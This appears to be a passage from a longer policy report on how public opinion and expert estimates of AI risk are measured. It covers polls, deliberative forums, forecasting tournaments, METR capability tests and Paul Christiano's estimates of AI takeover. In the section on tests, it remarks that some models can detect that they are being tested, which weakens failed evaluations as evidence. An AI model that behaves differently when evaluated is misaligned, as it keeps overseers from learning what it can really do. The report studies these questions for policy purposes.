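The institute also asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, and human extinction ranked near the top. People can consider extinction a strong reason for caution while thinking it unlikely. When YouGov asked Americans in late May whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

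Even so, the institute did not create the public's caution by asking leading questions. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, on the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, which found even more support for caution. Sponsors with very different aims, and pollsters such as Pew, all find majorities on the same side. The direction of opinion is therefore well established, but a rule that depended on the exact percentage would give a lot of power to whoever wrote the question.

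A survey also counts a passing irritation the same as a conviction that would change someone's vote. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than President Trump. AI regulation had the highest share answering "about the same", at 24%. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with AI. Many people who are uneasy about AI do not yet connect their unease with choosing between politicians, so politicians have had less reason to act on it than the headline figures suggest.

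### Using AI while souring on it

Americans used AI more between April 2025 and March 2026, even as their opinion of it worsened. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. The share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time stayed at about one in five. In Annenberg's survey, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, but only 17% expected it to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade.

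Believers in revealed preference judge comfort by behaviour rather than poll answers. They argue that people who keep using AI can't mind it very much, because complaining to a pollster requires no sacrifice, whereas giving up a useful tool does. Some evidence supports this view. In Britain, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it every week, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Experience might reassure people, or people who already liked AI may have been the ones who chose to use it. Judging by the American figures, wider use does not automatically bring wider comfort.

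Surveys can also count people as AI users when they have barely used it. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they had used AI, but only 23% used it regularly. Many of the other users may have tried a chatbot a few times and lost interest.

Regular use is weak evidence of acceptance when refusing would be expensive. For example, a freelance translator's clients might halve their rates because they assume she uses AI. She then subscribes to a chatbot so she can work twice as fast and keep her income. Her subscription shows that she would rather use AI than lose her clients, but not that she prefers this arrangement to the old one, which was no longer available to her.

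AI use is also weak evidence of public comfort when people who don't use AI bear some of the cost. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. A household near a data centre may pay more for power even if nobody in it has ever used a chatbot.

Finally, an individual can't change the pace of AI by choosing whether to use it. If the translator cancels her subscription, she loses the tool and the next model still comes out on the same day. Plenty of drivers would like a lower speed limit on their street but drive at the current one, because slowing down alone would make them late without making the street much safer. Similarly, a person who uses AI every day can tell a pollster that it is moving too fast without being inconsistent.

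### How a deliberative poll works

Deliberative polling surveys people before and after they study and discuss an issue. Its best-known advocate, James Fishkin, directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran one of the largest deliberative polls on AI with Meta in October 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people. Chang and colleagues describe the poll's steps in detail.

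YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked who would like to join a weekend of online discussion. About 5,500 were interested. The organisers invited roughly 4,000 of them and put the other 1,500 in a control group, which would answer the surveys but not join the discussions. In the end, 1,545 people took part in the discussions and 1,108 completed the control surveys.

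The participants then received briefing materials on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each. They discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software ran the meetings, queuing speakers, prompting quiet people to talk and intervening when someone was rude. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for everyone. Afterwards, the participants took the survey again. If their answers changed and the control group's did not, the change was probably due to the deliberation rather than that week's news.

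| Share agreeing, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 48% → 51% | 56% → 60% | 53% → 64% | 57% → 69% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |

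Participants in every country became more positive about AI, but also more aware of its biases and less willing to let chatbots use their conversations without telling them. When the proposal was to allow this only if users were told and could delete their history, support in the United States rose from 67% to 78%. Learning about AI helped participants separate the uses they liked from the ones they didn't, a distinction that a single question about pace can't measure.

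Deliberation also reduced the number of people without an opinion. Before the event, 19% of German participants didn't know whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour unpredictable, edgy answers, and afterwards 5% didn't. Deliberation should have this effect if non-attitudes are a problem, though confident answers given after a weekend's discussion may not last.

The people who deliberate may differ from those who don't. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov first surveyed took part, and they came from a panel that anyone can choose to join. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education and described the participants as highly representative, but such weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in technology. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar in October 2023. More than two years later, only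 63% of Americans told YouGov they had used AI at all, so the forum had probably attracted unusually keen users. They may have been more willing than the public to accept AI even before they deliberated.

### Newer forums on AI

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The law covers algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. These algorithms are not frontier models, but the event shows that a deliberative poll can deal with actual legislation as well as product design.

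A month later, the lab held a forum with 503 people from the United States and India on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash were partners. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if agents had safeguards, such as having to get the user's approval before completing an action. The lab planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

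An answer of "yes, if the user must approve it first" would be useful to a regulator because it contains a condition that a company can meet. If the answer is only "too fast", the company has to guess what would make people comfortable. But participants in the forums on chatbots and agents mainly discussed how AI should behave once people have it. The 2023 agenda ranged from whether chatbots should reveal that they are bots to whether people should have romantic relationships with them, and did not include whether a company should release a more capable model. Deliberative polls could include that question, but these forums provide little evidence of how the public would answer it.

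### Nesta's Social Readiness Advisory Label

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, wants to make deliberative polling a routine check on AI tools in public services. It has piloted an AI Social Readiness Advisory Label, which summarises how confident the public is in a particular tool for a specific task. Officials deciding whether to use the tool would read the label alongside technical evaluations.

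Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes how an independent AI expert assesses an AI tool against a standard list of risks. Nesta turns the assessment into short videos. Small groups watch the videos, discuss the tool's benefits and risks, and answer questions along the way. Nesta then combines the answers into a label with recommendations, and the developer publishes a response.

The first tool to go through the process was Consult, which a British government team built to sort responses to public consultations into themes. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) describes 18 sessions with 144 people, each lasting about three and a half hours. By the end, 67% agreed that Consult would benefit the consultation process. Fewer, 45%, said the benefits outweighed the risks, and 29% disagreed. More than three-quarters were still concerned that someone could manipulate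 the model, even after hearing what the developers planned to do about it.

The sessions also show that concern depends heavily on whether people are asked about AI in general or a particular tool. When Nesta asked about AI tools in general, more than half of the participants were very concerned about every risk on the list. They were much less concerned about the same risks from Consult, partly because it has a narrow job and people check its work. Asking only about AI in general would have missed that most of them were content with Consult. Public discomfort with AI's overall pace is therefore a poor guide to whether people would object to a particular product.

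A label like this would be difficult to apply to a frontier model because such a model has no single use. A short video can explain how Consult sorts responses, but not everything that a general-purpose model might do for millions of users, including people who want to misuse it. A label could also soon be out of date, because developers and customers adapt frontier models constantly. Nesta says that even Consult would need a new assessment after any significant change, such as removing human approval of the themes. Speed would be a smaller obstacle, since Nesta ran all 18 sessions in less than three weeks.

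The second pilot covered Magic Notes, a tool from the company Beam that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that 83% of the general public in the sessions felt positive about it. But more than 100 councils were already piloting the tool, and some participants asked why nobody had consulted the public sooner. The label could still influence how councils used Magic Notes, but it came too late to set how quickly the tool was introduced.

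### Who writes the briefing, who pays and who has to listen

Participants in a deliberative poll learn much of what they know from the organisers, so whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence. An advisory committee vetted the materials for the 2023 forum. Academics and non-profit groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology vetted those for the forum on agents. Nesta had Consult's own developer review the video scripts, along with an AI expert and Nesta staff. The developer is well placed to spot factual mistakes but has a reason to prefer an account that plays down the risks.

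Vetting is better at catching false statements than omissions. Participants can question the experts, but they are unlikely to ask about a danger that nobody has mentioned. Organisers could check how much this matters by giving half the groups a briefing from the company and the other half a briefing from its critics. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the results would deserve more trust.

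Much of the funding for this research comes from AI companies. Meta chose the four countries in the 2023 forum, and The Living Library describes a paper by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr on deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. By contrast, Nesta says that the Future of Life Institute, which is worried about AI, paid for the label project, and that staff from the teams behind both tools sat on the project's advisory group. Both tools still got favourable results, so the institute's worries evidently did not decide the outcome.

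A subtler conflict arises when organisers hope to make people more comfortable. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026) announced a symposium with industry leaders to look for ways to "improve understanding and comfort" with AI. Nesta likewise hopes its process will build public trust, and the share of Consult participants who trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the sessions. They may have learned that the safeguards were better than they had thought, and they may also have warmed to an institution that paid them at least £70 and listened to them for an afternoon. Either way, the sessions involved only 144 people and left everyone else as uneasy as before, so a company that treated the participants' answers as the public's could find that the public disagreed.

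None of these exercises obliges anyone to act on the results. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect, but does not commit the company to following participants' views. Nesta's label is advisory by design. The developers of both tools accepted all the public's recommendations, which is encouraging, but the ones for Consult were fairly easy to accept. They included considering alternatives to OpenAI's model, counting the tool's running costs and helping officials keep clear records. Most participants in both pilots supported the tool, so the pilots did not test whether a developer would hold back its product if the public wanted it to.

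## How reliable are expert estimates of AI risk?

Experts can measure fairly well what a frontier model does in a test. Their estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe are much less reliable, and some groups of experts give probabilities hundreds of times higher than others. Skilled forecasters have a track record on short-run questions about AI, and have mostly underestimated progress. But we can't tell from this record which group is right about catastrophe.

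### Tests, harm counts and probabilities

"Expert risk estimate" can mean a test of what a model can do, a count of the harm AI has already caused, or a probability an expert gives when asked. A regulator could make serious mistakes by treating one as another.

The evaluator METR gives models software tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, and few were long enough to measure its limit.

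METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure. Models did worst where success is hard to check automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two that top Epoch's own capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

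A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, which is the information company safety frameworks rely on. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model cannot do it, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability and some models can detect that they are being tested. Neither result gives the probability of harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how good everyone else's defences are.

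Counts of past harm need the least guesswork. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). But that total includes many crimes that didn't involve AI, and it measures losses only after they have happened.

Counts of past harms are least useful for estimating the risk of the worst ones. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe current technology, while people mainly worry about future systems.

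A few years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the risk from frontier AI is low. If the true risk were 63% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, three such years would rule out only annual risks above 63%.

A regulator has to ask people to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Forecasters can base their estimates on tests and counts of harms, but the regulator can't tell from a bare figure of 5% whether it came from months of work or a hunch.

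### How a forecaster arrives at a number

Researchers call getting a probability from someone "elicitation." The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, does it. Superforecasters have exceptional records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, which have mostly been about geopolitics.

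One question was what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Mayland first checked the definitions, including whether the industry might change what counts as self-driving. He then looked at the base rate, the share that self-driving cars already provided, which was 0.27% in late 2024. Next he estimated that this share was doubling every year, which would bring it to 2.2% after three years and 17.3% after six. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had been badly wrong and asked himself why. For example, an accident might have led regulators to tighten the rules, or Tesla might have suddenly turned many existing cars into taxis.

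The organisers combine the forecasters' answers, usually by taking the median, and score each person once the outcome is known. A common method for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The exact wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. The institute also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance at about 20% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician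 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

The 20% now looks far too low as a forecast of what AI could do. However, the question resolves only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises a solution, and it waits at least two years after publication. Some forecasters may have allowed for that delay. The delay can't fully explain the low forecast, because a week before the proof, forecasters elsewhere still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026).

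Organisers can also misreport answers. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute once asked experts what percentage of a panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, then described the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that 30% of the panel would say "rapid" might think there was no chance of a majority saying so.

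Forecasting a catastrophe is even harder, because there is no base rate for AI takeovers and no growth curve to extend, whereas Mayland could start from 0.27% and a doubling time. A forecaster can still define the question carefully and imagine being wrong, but the probability itself has to come from judgement.

### The 2023 survey and the 2022 tournament

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Each participant received one of three similar questions about extinction. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was about humans being unable to control AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years.

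*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the first version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. Both numbers are fair summaries, but a politician who wants to sound alarmed will quote the mean.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in 2016, too, researchers' median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly was 5%. The wording differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, it is odd that the figure did not change after seven years of dramatic progress. Perhaps researchers found the progress about as alarming as they had expected, or perhaps 5% is just what people write when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

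*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded 169 superforecasters and specialists for accuracy and for persuading each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold difference. Few participants changed their minds during the months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, observe that estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

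The eightfold difference could decide whether AI development is allowed at all. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 per year, and the AI experts' estimate of 3% is about 1 in 2,600. If a regulator applied the British nuclear industry's limit of 1 in 10,000 per year to extinction from AI, only the superforecasters' estimate would fall within it.

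### How the forecasts turned out

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

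| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts' better forecasts of AI progress do not necessarily mean that they understood AI better or that their higher estimate of extinction risk deserves more trust. Specialists may simply be optimistic about how fast their own fields move, and in AI that optimism happened to be right. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50,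 and the actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which is a good reason to prefer a panel to any single expert.

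The institute also found no link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys experts and superforecasters every month. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel gave separate answers for a world where AI stays a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

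| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts therefore disagree about risk partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. For example, an expert might accept both medians for 2100 and think that any progress short of rapid would be as safe as slow progress. If she puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%, her overall risk estimate is 3.6%. If a run of breakthroughs convinces her that the chance is 60%, her risk estimate rises to 6.8%, even though she has learned nothing new about whether people can control AI.

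Panellists have had reason to make that kind of revision. In the spring they expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. The median expert in that survey didn't expect AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work until 2050.

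The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. These forecasts are easier to use because events of that size have happened with other technologies, and the forecasters may live to see whether they were right.

The newest results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover benefits and include a forecast that life expectancy will rise by ten years if progress is rapid. The panel considers rapid progress the most dangerous scenario, but it is also the one in which a delay would forgo the most benefits.

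### The range of views in late 2026

Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by calling an AI takeover within three years a "high risk". He pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth and one person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

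A week later, Christiano described the risk of a takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He put the three-year risk at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so the larger figure probably reflects both the missing precautions and an expectation that the later years will be more dangerous.

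Christiano's estimate is far above LEAP's, which was 1% by 2030 even if progress is rapid. Part of the gap exists because he estimated the chance of a takeover, while LEAP asked about an event that kills a tenth of humanity. A takeover might not kill that many, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Timing also matters, because the LEAP panel answered before the summer's hacking incidents and the autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics.

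Other prominent researchers give estimates at the extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, puts it at effectively zero.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject such estimates altogether, are also much less worried than Christiano. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015%. Progress since then has not obviously alarmed Kapoor. After METR's November update, he said he was not surprised that models still fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

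### Why a good track record doesn't settle the question

Forecasters are often well calibrated on ordinary questions. A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026). AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the next task is to learn how their performance declines as questions become less traditional.

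Checking whether forecasters are well calibrated requires many similar events, such as elections or product launches. Human extinction can happen only once, and no one would survive to score the forecasts, so expert estimates of its probability can't be checked this way.

Waiting to see what happens also does little to show which estimates are reliable. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI takeover next year at 10% and another at 0.1%, and a regulator trusts them equally. If the year passes without a takeover, the regulator should trust the second expert only slightly more, by about 53% to 47%, because the first had given a safe year a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. It would take more than twenty safe years for the odds to reach ten to one in the second expert's favor, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

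Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that even a huge number of resolved questions might not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They compare a forecaster who gives the exact probability of every event with one who also knows the probabilities but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. The two forecasters differ only on very unlikely events, where the difference barely affects their scores. Being reasonably sure which forecaster was better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

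### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on expert estimates of AI risk. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Insurers predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in judging whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

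Expert estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and no settled theory covers either. By contrast, astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, though nobody has seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur and how much dust it would throw up.

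They also suspect that the estimates are too high. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but barely penalizes exaggerating a remote danger. A forecaster who is unsure whether the risk is 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to choose the larger number.

Molly Hickman replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that assigning probabilities even to such events is useful for policy. She worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she had a professional interest in the argument. According to a summary of the essay, one of her reasons is that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. This is a good defence of forecasts about test scores, since the tournament's underestimates of AI came to light only because people had written down numbers.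 But it does not help with forecasts of extinction, which no one will be able to check in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, those policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict freedom must prove their case. The dispute then becomes about who bears the burden of proof, which is partly a question of values. Someone who thinks that releasing a dangerous model also needs justifying would put the burden on the company.

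They also wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind, but that has become less true. According to Constantin, Christiano says he changed his view because of METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced within about a month. However, this evidence is mostly about what AI can do, and a sceptic could accept all of it and still expect people to stay in control.

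*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because you have firm evidence for only one star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because only two faces definitely aren't stars. The gap between the two numbers measures your ignorance. An estimate of 25% for an AI catastrophe could come from someone with strong evidence for that figure or from someone with almost no evidence who chose a number between the extremes, and a regulator should treat these two people differently.

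Lohn's method is an improvement because it shows how much is unknown, but a regulator would still have to choose which number to act on. Allowing a model to go ahead only when a catastrophe is implausible would block almost every model, while allowing it unless there is firm evidence that a catastrophe will happen would let almost every model through.

The case against using a precise probability as a trigger is strong. If a rule stopped deployment at 5% and allowed it at 4%, the outcome would depend on which experts the regulator invited and how it phrased the question. The estimates are better suited to deciding whether a danger deserves attention at all. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is a high probability for human extinction, and dismissing the risk as negligible would require great confidence that their estimate was far too high.

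### Who counts as an expert, and who employs them

Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% before the talks began, ten times the median of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to spend time on AI risk, and the same kind of selection may raise the estimates of a panel of safety researchers, who have chosen to make it their career.

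People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how it might go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many highly skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Safety specialists know those concepts, but many entered the field because they already found the arguments for AI risk convincing. Superforecasters have a better claim to neutrality, though Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasting community also attracts people who worry about extinction.

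LEAP deals with this by mixing professions. Its second survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The mixture limits the influence of any one field's habits, but about a third of those experts work at think tanks. A different mixture could produce a different median without anyone changing their mind, so a regulator should publish the results for each group separately.

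Employment can push an estimate in either direction. Someone with shares in an AI company loses money if a high estimate delays its next model. But alarm can also be good advertising, because saying a product might overthrow a government makes it sound powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". People who work on safety also have an interest in high estimates, because their grants and jobs depend on others believing in the danger.

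Christiano has several of these ties. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run safety work at OpenAI and the US AI Safety Institute, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), though he says he speaks as a private citizen. His main recommendation is that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. That would be expensive for OpenAI, so loyalty to the company is unlikely to explain his estimate. His long career in safety might explain it, but that career is also why he knows the subject well.

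A financial interest is a reason to check a claim but not to dismiss it. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that his forecast depended most on how seriously he took that remark. He gave it enough weight to forecast a 40% chance of a solution by 2030, twice the panel's median. OpenAI solved one first, about twenty months after Hassabis spoke.

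Outside evaluators avoid some of these conflicts, but they depend on the companies for access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason, especially for anyone who wants a slower pace. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't offer a different one without seeing it.

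## Why do the public and experts judge risk differently?

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, but they are not always less worried about the harm. The two groups differ partly because they know different things, and partly because specialists tend to measure a risk by deaths and losses, while other people also care about who chose the risk, who profits from it and whether anyone can stop it.

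### How far apart they are on AI

Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts and American adults in the second half of 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the adults. Most of the other adults were not pessimists. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 35% of all adults expected a negative effect, while 33% expected good and bad in equal measure and 16% were unsure.

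For the public sample, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by picking home addresses at random. To find experts, it listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered policy and ethics as well as engineering, and emailed those who lived in the United States. The answers of the 1,013 who responded can't be generalized to all AI experts, because nobody has reliable figures for the whole profession against which to weight the results. The respondents are also experts on AI, and not necessarily on risk.

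The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in April and May 2026, and 57.5% of its expert panel expected a positive effect, against 42.0% of its public panel. That gap is less than half as wide as Pew's. It may be narrower because the institute's public panel consists largely of people who had already taken part in research and may be unusually interested in AI. Americans had probably not warmed to AI between the two surveys, since pollsters who repeated their own questions found opinion getting worse.

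The gap also changes size, and sometimes direction, with the subject.

| Question | Public | Experts | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical care | 44% | 84% | Pew, 2024 |
| AI will be bad for elections | 50% | 61% | Pew, 2024 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% | Pew, 2024 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% | Pew, 2024 |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% | Pew, 2024 |
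| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 35% | 62% | LEAP, 2026 |

Experts are more pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on truck drivers' jobs, although the public is more pessimistic about jobs overall. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old driver from rural Minnesota, shares the experts' concern about trucking. He told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that he can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and that losing jobs, including his own, is his main concern about AI. The article mentions no technical training, but his job gives him a strong reason to pay attention.

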